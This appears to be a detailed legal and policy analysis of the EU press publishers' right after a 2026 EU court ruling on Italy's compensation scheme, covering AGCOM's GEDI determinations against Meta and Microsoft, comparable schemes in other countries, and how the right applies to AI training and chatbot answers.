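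One further objection seems mistaken. AGCOM stated that GEDI had not taken redirect revenue into account, but according to AGCOM's own summary, GEDI subtracted it in the 2024 version of its proposal. The criticism applies only to the first proposal. The other objections were enough to justify the rejection, and the error did not affect AGCOM's own calculation, which also deducted redirect revenue.

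Applying GEDI's published percentages in turn (16%, 29% and 70%) to AGCOM's figure for Meta's Italian revenue gives about €48 million before redirect revenue. GEDI's actual claim is redacted and relied on a different revenue estimate, but this calculation shows the effect of including Instagram, using a share of the whole news market and leaving out any step for removing content that doesn't qualify.

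Less of Meta's method is public. Meta started with the advertising revenue from Facebook's feed in Italy, attributed part of it to news, and divided that part among publishers. AGCOM could not reconstruct the calculation because it had neither the revenue figure nor enough detail about the research behind the share attributed to news.

Meta's method of dividing the money left out the number of journalists, investment, codes of conduct and the publisher's age, and tended to reward only the publishers with the best engagement. AGCOM allows proposals to use a different calculation from its own, but they must take its criteria into account. The statute itself lists three of the four factors Meta left out, so the proposal would have failed even if Meta had disclosed every figure.

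Meta also argued that Facebook's rate should be as low as possible and certainly below 10%, but under AGCOM's guidance it cannot fall below 11%. A publisher that scores nothing on the other criteria still gets at least 24 points for audience, staff and age, and the platform's discounts can remove at most seven points for investment and six for codes. The regulation itself sets only a maximum rate, so Meta's argument depends on overturning the guidance, which it had challenged in a separate case.

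### What news is worth to Facebook

Estimates of the share of Facebook's revenue that comes from news vary more than estimates for any other part of the calculation. AGCOM reviewed several studies, which helped it choose what to measure, but it took no figures from them because they covered other countries and periods.

Meta filed *Meta and the News* (2023), a report by Jeffrey Eisenach that it had commissioned from NERA Economic Consulting. According to the report, posts with links to news articles make up less than 3% of what people see in their Facebook feeds worldwide. The figure came from Meta's internal estimates, and AGCOM had neither an explanation of how it was calculated nor a figure for Italy. The estimate covers only posts with links, so it would miss news that appears as text, pictures or video alone.

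Eisenach went further and argued that link previews reduce Facebook's advertising revenue, because people click on them and leave the site. That may be correct for a single visit, but news could still give people a reason to come back. Social media companies have acknowledged to AGCOM that news makes the feed more valuable in ways that are hard to measure. Eisenach also found that publishers get 1% to 1.5% of their revenue from the traffic and audience Facebook brings them.

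The academic estimates are higher. *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen, Schiffrin and colleagues, 2023) estimated what Google and Meta owed American publishers. It attributed 13.2% of time spent on Facebook to news and applied that share to Facebook's revenue. AGCOM reports a second estimate of 20%, which combines an earlier study's method with Meta's statement to the US House of Representatives that people spent an average of 48.6 minutes a day on Facebook.

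That earlier study was *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues. It was a randomised experiment on how social media affects well-being, and its survey of news habits was only a by-product. Participants reported spending about 52 minutes a day on online news and almost 60 on Facebook. Using Meta's figure of 48.6 minutes instead of 60 raises the news share by more than a fifth, because the same amount of news reading is divided by a smaller total.

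Jean-Hugues Roy (2020), in *Facebook profits from Canadian media content*, used posts from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public content on Facebook. News made up 8.9% of the posts in the Canadian sample but attracted only 5.3% of the interactions. News posts therefore drew fewer interactions than the average post, which is another reason to be careful about measuring revenue by counting posts. The sample also provides little information about what people share privately with friends.

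The next table repeats the worked example with each estimate, keeping everything else the same. The payments are still invented, but the differences between them show how much the payment depends on the choice of study.

| Estimate | News share | Payment in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenach: news links in feeds, worldwide | Under 3% | Under €0.18 million |
| Roy: interactions, Canada | 5.3% | €0.56 million |
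| Roy: posts, Canada | 8.9% | €1.15 million |
| Holder and colleagues: time, United States | 13.2% | €1.86 million |
| News Media Alliance: Google clicks, United States | 16% | €2.32 million |
| Holder and colleagues: time, with Meta's 48.6 minutes | 20% | €2.97 million |

AGCOM's estimate, based on Italian data for 2022, would be more useful to both sides than any of these. But it is redacted, so other publishers and platforms cannot compare it with the other estimates or use it in their own negotiations.

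AGCOM chose to measure time rather than posts and interactions because advertisers buy ads where their customers spend time, and because longer visits give a platform more data for targeting. Meta replied that advertising revenue does not rise in proportion to content views. Neither argument settles what the regulation means by revenue that must "derive" from news.

Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, three of them on news. AGCOM's method attributes 10% of the revenue to news. But if news disappeared and they watched three more minutes of videos instead, Facebook would show as many advertisements as before and might lose no revenue. Social media companies make this argument to AGCOM, saying that users readily replace one kind of content with another.

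The amount Facebook would lose without news is closer to what it would pay in an ordinary negotiation, since a company rarely pays more for a licence than the licence is worth to it. But almost any kind of post looks worthless by this test when taken alone, even though Facebook would have no revenue if all posts disappeared. Attributing revenue by time avoids this problem and suits a scheme meant to help publishers recover their investments. However, it can produce a price so high that a platform would rather show no news, which the EU court's ruling allows.

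### The Microsoft determination

AGCOM's *Delibera 278/24/CONS* (2024) had already used the formula for GEDI's claim against Microsoft over Bing. GEDI had filed that claim on 7 August 2023, four weeks before its application against Meta. AGCOM (2024) announced that it had again rejected both sides' proposals and made its own calculation, with one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voting against.

The Microsoft sum became public through the press. 9colonne's *Microsoft ordered to compensate Repubblica publisher* reported €335,330 for 2021 and €393,510 for 2022, almost €729,000 in total. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gedi vs Microsoft, Agcom sets fair compensation for online content* reported a total of $780,000, slightly less than the $792,000 total of 9colonne's dollar figures. GEDI's chief executive, Maurizio Scanavino, said the group would now open negotiations with the other platforms on the Italian market.

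The 2022 figure allows a rough estimate of Bing's advertising revenue from GEDI's articles, after deducting redirect revenue. In the Meta case, GEDI earned 39 points for its audience, staff, investment and age, which do not depend on the platform. If AGCOM scored these criteria the same way for Microsoft, the rate must have been between 32% and 65%, depending on the remaining criteria. The revenue would then have been between about €0.6 million and €1.2 million.

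These sums are a poor guide to what Facebook owes, because the two services differ in size and in how they earn money from news. There are few other precedents. *Fair remuneration for online publishing*, by the law firm GMDE, counts just over twenty applications since the regulation took effect and lists four notable determinations. Two concern media monitoring and press review firms, one concerns Bing and one concerns Facebook.

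## What happens when no agreement follows

AGCOM's figure does not oblige Meta to pay GEDI. The regulator told the Council of State that the amount binds neither the parties nor the courts. L'Indipendente nevertheless described AGCOM's GEDI decision as obliging Facebook to pay, and 9colonne similarly wrote in a headline on the Bing case that Microsoft had been "ordered" to compensate GEDI.

The terminology can mislead readers about AGCOM's power. Under paragraph 10 of Article 43-bis, which AGCOM quotes in its decision, the regulator "indicates" (*indica*) which side's proposal meets the criteria, or indicates an amount of its own if neither does. The same paragraph preserves the right to go to the ordinary courts. The AGCOM regulation uses a firmer verb, *delibera* ("resolves"), and the GEDI decision is titled a "determination", but AGCOM's own regulation cannot give it more power than the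 statute does.

Companies can be fined only for failing to supply information, and the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) mentions penalties only for that failure. L'Indipendente wrote that authorities could set the sums due and penalise companies that did not comply, which wrongly suggests that companies could be fined for refusing to pay.

Withholding the data used to set a price is therefore riskier for a platform than refusing to pay it. The maximum fine for withholding data would be about €15 million for Meta, whereas AGCOM valued Bing's use of GEDI's articles in 2022 at less than €400,000.

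### Going to court

The freedom to decline a licence makes most sense for future uses. The GEDI determination covers 2022, which had ended before GEDI asked Meta to negotiate. If Facebook's previews needed permission that year and Meta had none, rejecting AGCOM's price leaves those uses unlicensed, not free of charge.

The EU court accepted fair compensation only as the price of permission, so no one owes it without a signed licence. GEDI would probably have to sue for infringement instead and prove that Meta did something GEDI was entitled to forbid. If compensation were separate from the exclusive rights, as Meta argues, a publisher could perhaps claim it as a debt.

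That would reopen every argument about very short extracts, users' posts and implied consent. Canella Camaiora warn publishers that it is not enough to say that news circulates on Facebook. They also warn platforms that it is not enough to point to the traffic that links bring to newspapers, and that a platform has to distinguish its links from its reproductions.

If GEDI won, a judge could order Meta to stop the infringing uses and compensate GEDI for past ones. AGCOM's figure would be useful evidence of what a licence would have cost, but Meta could challenge it for being based entirely on publishers' own posts.

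Article 43-bis also mentions an action for abuse of economic dependence, in which the publisher would need to show that it depends on the platform and that the platform exploited this. That may be difficult for a large group that gets little of its traffic from Facebook. A local paper that gets much of its audience there would have a better case, but it would also have less money for legal action.

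A publisher doesn't have to wait for AGCOM before suing. Going to AGCOM first still makes sense, because the regulator can demand the platform's figures and won't take a case that is already in court. The drawback is delay; GEDI waited two years.

Meta challenges AGCOM's decisions in the administrative courts, whereas a publisher's claim against Meta goes to the ordinary courts. An administrative court could therefore uphold AGCOM's method while an ordinary court finds that Facebook never used the articles in the legal sense.

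### What each side can do instead

| Choice | Main cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher refuses permission | Readers and redirect revenue from the platform | A written refusal naming the titles and uses, and copies of any previews that still appear |
| Publisher licenses for free | The compensation, and a weaker position in later talks | Terms stating which uses the licence covers and for how long |
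| Publisher sues | Legal fees, delay and an uncertain award | Dated previews, who posted them, how the platform recommended them, and their likely value |
| Platform takes a licence | The price, which other publishers may then cite | A calculation that both sides can check |
| Platform shows bare links | Less attractive posts and perhaps fewer clicks | Records of when the display changed, and for which titles |
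| Platform stops carrying news | Whatever news adds to the service, and political trouble | Proof that the withdrawal is real and covers everyone's posts |

A newspaper that refuses to let Facebook use its articles would also have to stop posting them there, or expressly reserve its rights over redistribution, to avoid implying consent. Readers would still share its articles, and if Facebook kept generating previews from them, the publisher would have to go to court.

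L'Indipendente thought free licences plausible for smaller titles but hard for large groups to accept. The wording of a free licence matters because a platform may seek wider permission through its standard terms. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation on 30 October into terms that could let Meta collect content from the websites of publishers using its services and build products with it. Publishers would have no say in whether or how Meta used the material. Meta had paused the new terms two days earlier to consult industry groups, and the CMA has not decided whether they break the law. An Italian publisher offering a free licence would be wise to limit it to displaying articles on Facebook and to state that later changes to Meta's terms don't extend it.

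The cheapest way for a platform to keep news without a licence is to show bare links. Facebook would have to remove the picture and description, and the headline too unless it counted as a very short extract. Readers could still reach the publisher's site through the links, but fewer might do so, and the publisher would receive no compensation for the links. Previews already shown would be a separate matter.

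The platform can also keep showing previews without a licence and wait for someone to sue. This may be its most attractive choice, because if a court eventually awards only what a licence would have cost, the platform loses little beyond interest and legal fees, while the publisher goes years without the money. Waiting becomes expensive only if judges award more than the licence price or order the platform to stop.

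The invented figures from the earlier worked example show how the other outcomes compare. In that example, Meta earned €2.65 million from GEDI's articles, GEDI earned €0.5 million from readers sent by Facebook, and AGCOM set a payment of €1.33 million.

| Outcome | GEDI gains, € million | Meta gains, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Paid licence | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| Free licence | 0.50 | 2.65 |
| No GEDI articles on Facebook | 0 | 0 |

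On these numbers, both companies do better with a paid licence than with no articles. But Meta might lose much less without the articles than the €2.65 million that the formula attributes to them. If that loss is below €1.33 million, Meta saves money by dropping the articles. GEDI would then be better off with a free licence than with nothing, and Meta could use that in the talks.

### Withdrawing news while talks continue

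The freedom not to use articles conflicts with the ban on limiting a publisher's visibility during negotiations. If a search engine removes a newspaper from its results three weeks after the newspaper asks for payment, the newspaper can argue that this is the pressure the ban is meant to prevent. The search engine can reply that it no longer uses the articles, so the duties that depend on use have ended. Canella Camaiora, writing about the judgment, thinks the duties make sense only if the platform uses the articles or intends to, which supports the search engine.

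If that reply always worked, a platform could escape the ban by breaking it. Under the EU court's wording, however, a provider must neither use the articles nor *intend* to use them. A search engine that removes a newspaper but keeps bargaining over the price evidently still intends to use its articles, so the ban should continue to protect the newspaper. If the search engine ends the talks and continues to leave the articles out, it is exercising a freedom that the Court expressly recognised. No court has yet adopted this distinction, but it would preserve both the ban and the freedom not to use the articles.

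Intention is hard to prove, so judges would have to look at the platform's conduct. Removing one publisher's articles just after that publisher asks for money looks like retaliation. A change that covers all news and was planned before the request looks more like a business decision. An offer to restore the articles in return for a free licence would be strong evidence that the platform still intends to use them.

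A platform might sincerely want to use a publisher's articles, but only for free. If the publisher rejects that condition, it is unclear whether a court would still treat the platform as intending to use them. Even if it did, the publisher would gain only visibility and data during the talks, because payment still depends on a licence.

Facebook has more freedom than a search engine to remove a publisher's content, because the ban probably doesn't cover the feed. A publisher whose content disappeared from the feed would probably have to rely on competition law or a claim of economic dependence.

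If a platform stops showing previews, a publisher could still claim payment for those it showed earlier. The publisher should also be able to ask for data on that period, since the platform was using its articles then.

### Canada's experience

Meta has already stopped carrying news in Canada. The country's Online News Act, passed in 2023, was designed to make Google and Meta fund journalism "by paying for linking to the news", as the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) puts it in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*. Meta responded that summer by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram. The block was still in place in November 2026, according to Murray (2026) in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*.

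Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year for an exemption from Canada's Online News Act, under a five-year deal that expires in 2029, according to the media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*. An independent body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money to news organisations.

Meta's news block in Canada has gaps. Meta lets peripheral Canadian outlets post stories from the news agency The Canadian Press every day, howardalaw reported, and a legal challenge to Meta's conduct had been pending for 290 days at the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Similar gaps would weaken a platform's defence in Italy, because news agencies can also hold the press publishers' right. A platform that blocked newspapers but showed previews of agency stories might still be using protected material.

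Meta's block on news in Canada has lasted more than three years, so Italian publishers have to take seriously the possibility that Meta will withdraw news in Italy too. Canadian publishers had to look for readers elsewhere, and howardalaw wrote that many had adjusted to YouTube and TikTok. Neither that move nor the length of the block shows how much of their audience they lost, or whether Canadians used Facebook less.

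Meta now wants to bring news back to Canada without paying for links. Rachel Curran, its director of public policy in Canada, told *Politico* in early November that the matter would "very likely" be resolved through Canada's trade talks with the United States, and that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026) quoted these remarks in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* and saw them as a pressure tactic. He expected the government to repeal the Online News Act or change it heavily, since he could not imagine Meta allowing links that it had to pay for.

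The rumoured deal would exempt Meta from the Act. According to howardalaw, Meta would restore news from mainstream outlets, seek paid licences with publishers of its choice for its AI products, and fund two salaries at the Canadian Journalism Collective. The account relies on one anonymous official, and Paul Deegan of the publishers' association News Media Canada was confident that the deal was only a rumour. Culture minister Marc Miller refused to discuss any talks with Meta, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026).

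The trade union Unifor was worried enough by the reports to write to Miller on 2 December. Its *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) refers to reports that the government was close to exempting Meta before trade talks broke down in August. Geist argued that Canada had already largely abandoned its attempt to make platforms pay. The 2026 budget included about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed public support for culture and news, of which about C$500 million was tax credits for journalists' wages.

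If Meta gets its exemption, the block will have worked as a negotiating tactic, because Meta will have gone more than three years without paying under the Act and then got the news back for free. Under the test suggested above, a platform's bargaining for the return of news would be evidence that it still intended to use it.

A complete block is less likely in Italy than in Canada because Facebook could avoid the Italian rules by removing previews, whereas the Canadian law also covers links. L'Indipendente gave another reason, that the combined reaction of EU member states would put far more pressure on Meta than Ottawa could. That pressure would strongly deter Meta from blocking news across the EU, but less so from blocking it only in Italy. An Italy-only block would still be of limited use to Meta if other member states adopted similar schemes.

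If Meta blocked news, a group like GEDI might lose fewer readers than the Canadian example suggests, because little of the largest publishers' traffic comes from Facebook. Smaller titles could lose much more. A publisher can estimate its potential losses from the redirect revenue it already has to calculate for AGCOM.

### Payments and deals in Italy since the ruling

There is no public sign that Meta has paid GEDI. After the May ruling, L'Indipendente reported that Meta was willing to face GEDI in court and stressed that it would owe money only when its platforms hosted the articles. This suggests Meta was not about to accept AGCOM's figure. In October, the publishers' federation FIEG was still hoping for the "full and effective" application of the right, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. FIEG would probably have mentioned a payment from Meta if there had been one.

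Deals with other Italian publishers are no more visible. Il Messaggero's *Equo compenso, l'appello di Barachini* reports an appeal by Alberto Barachini, the government's undersecretary for publishing, to make agreements between publishers and platforms easier. He saw the large platforms' opacity as an obstacle. Meta does sign contracts with news companies when it wants their material for AI. The partners howardalaw lists are Reuters, News Corp, *Fox News*, *Newsmax* and *Le Monde*, none of them Italian.

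The lack of an announced settlement is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because Meta asked AGCOM to keep any sum confidential and would probably want the same in a private settlement. A settlement with GEDI would also have to deal with the years after 2022, for which the GEDI determination sets no price.

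## Whether other countries' schemes pass the same test

The May ruling binds every national court in the EU that faces a similar question, but no court outside the EU. It permits schemes like Italy's but does not require them, so a member state that has only copied Article 15 into its own law doesn't have to add a regulator, a duty to provide data or a visibility rule.

A publisher in a state that lacks such rules might still argue that its right is worthless without them. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, the Court held that Article 15 protects the effective exercise of publishers' rights as well as their mere enjoyment. But the Court also left the detailed rules to national legislatures, so the argument is better suited to lobbying than to litigation. The publishers' associations behind European Press Publishers seem to agree, since they asked member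 states to "consider the implications of this ruling", which is a request for new laws.

Wolters Kluwer lists Belgium, Czechia, Poland and France as countries that already have comparable rules, which involve a public authority in mediation or pricing and place extra duties on platforms. A platform cannot defeat one of these schemes merely by showing that it differs from those in other countries, because the Court accepted, on PPC Land's reading, that some fragmentation is inherent in current EU copyright law. But the further a scheme departs from Italy's, the less the ruling supports it. Letting a regulator set a price that binds the parties is the departure most likely to cause trouble.

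### Belgium's referral

Belgium may have such a regulator, and its scheme is already before the EU court. A law of 19 June 2022 set up a mechanism for press publishers and online service providers to negotiate. In January 2023 Google, Meta, Spotify, the streaming service Streamz and a group of record companies asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul parts of the law. That court referred the matter to the EU court in September 2024 as Case C-663/24, *Streamz and Others*.

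The Belgian Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 98/2024* (2024) summarises the companies' complaints. Google said the law deprived it of its freedom of contract because the telecoms regulator (IBPT or BIPT) takes binding decisions if the two sides have not agreed within four months of starting talks. It also objected that providers had only a month to hand over data, that the scope of this duty was unclear, and that the law lacked proper safeguards for what they disclosed.

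Meta complained that the law could be read as requiring negotiations regardless of the type of use or service, and that passages in the preparatory documents seemed to suggest that payment would follow. Providers must also give publishers "up-to-date, relevant and complete" information on request, which Meta feared could expose its trade secrets.

Both companies made these statements to show that the law harmed them enough to let them sue, so they had good reason to make it sound as harsh as possible. Their descriptions are still a useful list of what the Belgian judges will have to check against the Court's conditions.

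Meta's point about use is the easiest to resolve. Italy's statute requires providers to negotiate only if they use or intend to use press publications. If the Belgian text can be read to include the same limit, national judges have to read it that way, and much of Meta's objection no longer applies.

Google's point about binding decisions is harder, partly because "binding" could mean two things. The regulator might set the price of a licence but leave the publisher free to withhold it and the platform free to stop using the articles. That would be close to what the Court approved in May. Or the regulator might impose the licence itself. A publisher bound by such a decision would lose its right to refuse, which the Court does not allow. If the decision bound only the platform, the publisher would keep that right, but the state would need to justify a much greater restriction on the platform's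 freedom of contract than any in the Italian scheme.

Advocate General Szpunar, who also advised on the Italian case, gave his opinion on 19 November 2026. He considers that EU law does not in principle rule out the Belgian mechanism for press publishers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). In his view, an administrative authority may supervise the talks, and providers may have to supply data, but only what is necessary, and publishers must keep it confidential. Publishers must be able to refuse permission or grant it for free.

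He added, referring to the May judgment, that the parties must remain free not to conclude a contract. In the Italian case, the Court included that condition in its reasoning but did not state it explicitly in its formal answer. If the judges now adopt it for Belgium, a government that wants to impose licences will find it much harder to rely on the Italian ruling. The Belgian scheme would survive only if BIPT's decisions leave both sides free to refuse a contract.

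### What the Belgian case could mean for publishers' own posts

Szpunar also returned to a question the Court avoided in May. He thinks the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers put their own publications on an online service. But when a provider reuses a publication that the publisher has already put online, he regards this as a separate act that needs the publisher's permission.

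How these two statements fit together matters a great deal for GEDI, because AGCOM based its whole estimate on posts that publishers made on Facebook themselves. If *La Repubblica* posts an article on its Facebook page and Facebook recommends the post to strangers, the recommendation could count as the provider's reuse of something already online, which is roughly AGCOM's theory. But the second statement might cover only articles that a platform takes from elsewhere, such as a newspaper's own website.

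The narrower reading seems more likely, because it fits Szpunar's 2025 view that publishers are not entitled to payment for their own posts, and there is no sign in the press release that he has changed his mind. But the release is worded loosely enough that AGCOM and GEDI could quote it in their favour.

The judges may avoid the question again, because the Belgian case is as abstract as the Italian one. The companies are challenging a statute rather than a particular demand for payment. If the judges do answer, they will settle much of what national courts would otherwise have to decide about Facebook's feed.

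### The part of the Belgian law that may fall

The Belgian case also covers payments to authors and performers, and Szpunar was less favourable on that part. Belgium gives them a right to be paid directly by content-sharing and streaming services even after they have assigned their exclusive rights to a producer. They cannot waive or transfer this right, and must exercise it through collecting societies.

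*Big Tech fights Belgium's creator-pay law at EU court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, Google, Meta, Spotify and Sony told the Court that the law made platforms pay creators beyond what the 2019 directive was meant to require. Szpunar accepted that a state may separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, provided that authors and performers can still authorise a use free of charge and that the same use is not paid for twice.

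His main objection concerned licences that cover several countries. If the Belgian right prevents a service from getting one licence that includes Belgium, he considers it contrary to the freedom to provide services across the EU. Press publishers' claims don't raise this problem in the same form, so the Court could rule against the authors' provisions and leave the publishers' mechanism in place. A headline saying that Belgium had "lost" would then be as misleading as the headlines saying that Meta had to pay Italian newspapers.

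The case was still pending in early December 2026. The judges heard it on 6 and 7 July, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* (2026) announced. They began deliberating after Szpunar's opinion. No date for the judgment is public. After the judgment, the Belgian Constitutional Court will decide whether to annul any of the law.

### France's new regulator

France implemented the press publishers' right in July 2019, before the Belgian judgment and before any other member state. Its statute requires the publisher's permission and ties payment to the revenue from the use, but it did not provide an authority to turn to when talks failed.

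French publishers turned instead to the competition authority, which held Google to almost the same duties that Italy wrote into its copyright law, including the duty to supply data. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024, but the fines went to the French state. Google has signed agreements with many French publishers, mostly without disclosing the sums.

The competition route is also limited because rules on abuse of dominance apply only to a dominant company, so each case starts with an argument about markets. A duty in copyright law, by contrast, applies to any provider that uses the articles.

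A bill sponsored by the deputy Erwan Balanant closes this gap. The National Assembly adopted it on 26 March 2026. In *Neighboring rights for the press*, Szczepanski (2026) emphasised the bill's transparency requirements for platforms, which she called unprecedented, and thought it could become a test case for the future European review of the 2019 directive. A committee of the Sénat (2026) supported giving new tasks to Arcom, the French audiovisual and digital regulator, to rebalance power between publishers and platforms. The full Senate then amended the bill on 16 June.

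The French parliament gave the law final approval on 19 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion in the Belgian case. *Droits voisins* (Boero, 2026) reports that Arcom can now demand data, impose penalties and even set the payment. The law appeared in the country's official journal on 27 November (Satellifacts, *PPL Droits voisins*, 2026).

According to an earlier report by Satellifacts, France notified the bill to the European Commission on 19 June, which opened a standstill period until 22 September. Italy had not notified its rules, and Meta used that omission against it. A platform challenging the French law on this ground would now have to show that Parliament changed the text substantially after the notification.

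France is well placed to meet the Court's other conditions. Under its 2019 statute, providers pay for permission to use articles, so a publisher can refuse, and a provider that does not use the articles has nothing to license. The doubt, as in Belgium, is whether Arcom can force the parties into a contract at the price it sets. If either side can decline that price, the scheme is close to Italy's. If not, France cannot count on the May ruling to defend it. The size of the penalties will also matter, since the Court's approval of Italy's fine depended partly on its relation to the provider's turnover.

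### Germany's collecting society and Spain's old levy

Germany organises bargaining through collecting societies rather than a media regulator. Its 2021 law grants publishers the exclusive right, and many of them have entrusted it to the collecting society Corint Media. German law requires collecting societies to license users on reasonable terms, and users to supply the information needed to charge them. When the two sides disagree, an arbitration board at the German patent office can propose a settlement, and either side can then go to court.

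A publisher can refuse permission under this system, but it has to do so earlier than in Italy. Once it has handed its rights to the society, the society must license everyone who accepts reasonable terms. A publisher that wants to exclude one platform therefore has to withhold the relevant rights from the society. This should satisfy the Court as long as joining is voluntary. Szpunar had mentioned collective management as a permissible way to adjust how publishers give consent.

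One of the few public figures also comes from Germany. Corint Media asked Google for €420 million for 2022. In 2023 the two companies agreed on a provisional €3.2 million a year while the dispute over the proper amount continued. Corint's request was about 130 times the provisional payment, a wider gap than even the estimates of news's value to Facebook would suggest. This shows that an exclusive right does little on its own to settle a price.

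Spain's former scheme would fail the Court's test. A 2014 law entitled publishers to compensation from aggregators that displayed extracts of their articles, and publishers could not waive this right. Google closed its Spanish news service rather than pay. In 2021, Spain replaced the scheme with an exclusive right that publishers can license individually, and Google News returned the next year.

| Country | Price if talks fail | Can the publisher refuse? | Data | Public figures |
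|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | AGCOM indicates an amount that binds nobody | Yes, on the reading the Court requires | Due within 30 days | About €729,000 set for Bing's use of GEDI's articles over two years |
| Belgium | BIPT decides, with binding effect according to Google | The law must allow it, in Szpunar's view | Due within a month, according to Google | No sum given in the EU case |
| France | Arcom can set it under the 2026 law | Yes | Arcom can demand it | Google's agreements mostly confidential |
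| Germany | Arbitration board proposes, courts can decide | Yes, by keeping rights out of the society | Users inform the society | €3.2 million a year from Google, provisionally |

Italy's figure covers one publisher and a small search engine, while Germany's covers many publishers and the largest search engine, so the figures do not rank the schemes.

### Australia's route through competition law

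Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, in force since 2021, is part of competition law and gives publishers no new intellectual property right. The Treasurer (the finance minister) can designate a platform, which must then negotiate with registered news businesses. If the two sides can't agree on payment, arbitrators normally choose one side's final offer, and their choice binds both.

The code covers links as well as extracts, so an Australian publisher does not have to prove that a preview is too long or that Facebook is the one using it. Those arguments took up most of the GEDI case. Final offers also discourage extreme claims, since an arbitrator is likely to reject the less reasonable figure. GEDI and Meta might have opened with much closer figures under such a rule.

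An EU state could not copy Australia's news bargaining code and say that it implements Article 15. Under the code, platforms are not paying for permission to use publishers' work, and the arbitrators' decision is binding. The state would have to defend the code as competition law and show separately that it respects the freedom to conduct a business.

In practice the code worked as a threat. Google and Meta signed agreements with Australian publishers to avoid designation, and by the end of 2024 the Treasurer had designated no platform. Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its agreements. The government responded that December by proposing a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so a platform could not avoid it by removing news, as Meta had done in Canada. In the EU, the condition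 about use would prevent a state from basing such a charge on the press publishers' right. The Court was not asked whether a state could introduce it as an ordinary tax.

### Turkey and the United Kingdom

The ruling has also entered debate in Turkey, which is outside the EU. Haberler's *AB'den dijital telif kararı Türkiye'ye örnek olabilir* (2026) presented the decision as a possible example for the country. It reported that Furkan Akıncı, a Turkish academic, said in June 2026 that the decision could affect Turkey because it faced a similar problem. The influence can only be political, because the Court's conditions do not bind Turkish legislators. They could borrow Italy's data duty or AGCOM's formula, but they could equally choose binding arbitration.

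Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing Article 15 and did not adopt the right. British publishers therefore have to rely on ordinary copyright and competition law. The competition regulator, the CMA, is investigating Meta under competition law. It will first assess whether Meta is dominant in a relevant British market, and then whether Meta abuses that dominance through its terms on using content from businesses' websites, including for AI features.

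The CMA acted after complaints from the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, and the Movement for an Open Web. Before pausing the new terms, Meta had moved their start from 30 October 2026 to 20 November after discussions with the regulator. The pause did not stop the investigation. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the CMA will also examine Meta's current terms and expects to gather evidence until January 2027. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its turnover. *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Meta as welcoming "the opportunity to explain our approach".

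The CMA's concern resembles the condition that a publisher must be able to refuse. If a newspaper can reach its readers on Facebook only by accepting terms that also let Meta use the newspaper's website, its consent to that use is hardly free. But an investigation of this kind examines whether the terms are unfair, and a finding against Meta would not establish what British publishers' articles are worth.

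British law has a tool for that, a final offer mechanism similar to Australia's. The CMA can use it only against companies it has designated as having "strategic market status", and Meta is not one of them. The CMA's board will consider the next candidates in spring 2027. Until then, the CMA can impose interim measures if it needs to prevent significant damage to publishers. It is separately asking Meta about a subscription service, Meta One, after small businesses raised concerns about posting external links without subscribing.

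## What the ruling means for AI training and AI news summaries

Some early reports connected the Meta judgment to disputes over AI. Tech Digest mentioned it alongside claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and others trained AI systems on other people's work without permission. According to The Next Web, the European Publishers Council called the decision "crucial" as AI uses of journalism accelerate. PPC Land said the judgment could inform payment schemes for AI, but acknowledged that the Italian system dealt with an older and narrower problem.

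The case concerned a social network's use of news. The Italian court did not ask about AI, so the judgment matters to AI companies only through its general account of the press publishers' right.

*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) directly concerns AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot. It claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind Gemini, and reproduced them in answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that the Budapest court sent its questions on 3 April 2025 to the EU Court of Justice, which heard the case on 10 March 2026.

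Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the judges then began deliberating and will give judgment later.

### Training, fetching and answering

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. The developer may copy news articles to train the model. When a user later asks about the news, the chatbot may fetch current articles from the web and base its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation or "grounding".

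The law treats these acts differently. The table's second and third columns are mostly based on Szpunar's opinion, and the last column applies the directive's exclusion for very short extracts.

| Act | Does the press publishers' right apply? | Does an exception help? | Could it be a very short extract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying articles for training | No, because training is not an online use | Yes, the text and data mining exception, unless the rightholder has opted out | Unlikely, because developers usually copy whole articles |
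| Fetching an article | Yes, but some technical copies are free | It depends on the circumstances, including lawful access | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Showing the answer | Yes, if it recognisably reuses the article's expression and replaces the article | The mining exception covers copying, not making articles available to the public | Possibly, if it repeats only a few words |

### Training and the mining exception

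Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers. If the Court agrees that training is not an online use, AGCOM cannot set compensation for it under the present Italian law, because Article 43-bis entitles publishers to compensation for online uses. AGCOM could still set compensation for a chatbot's use of articles in its answers.

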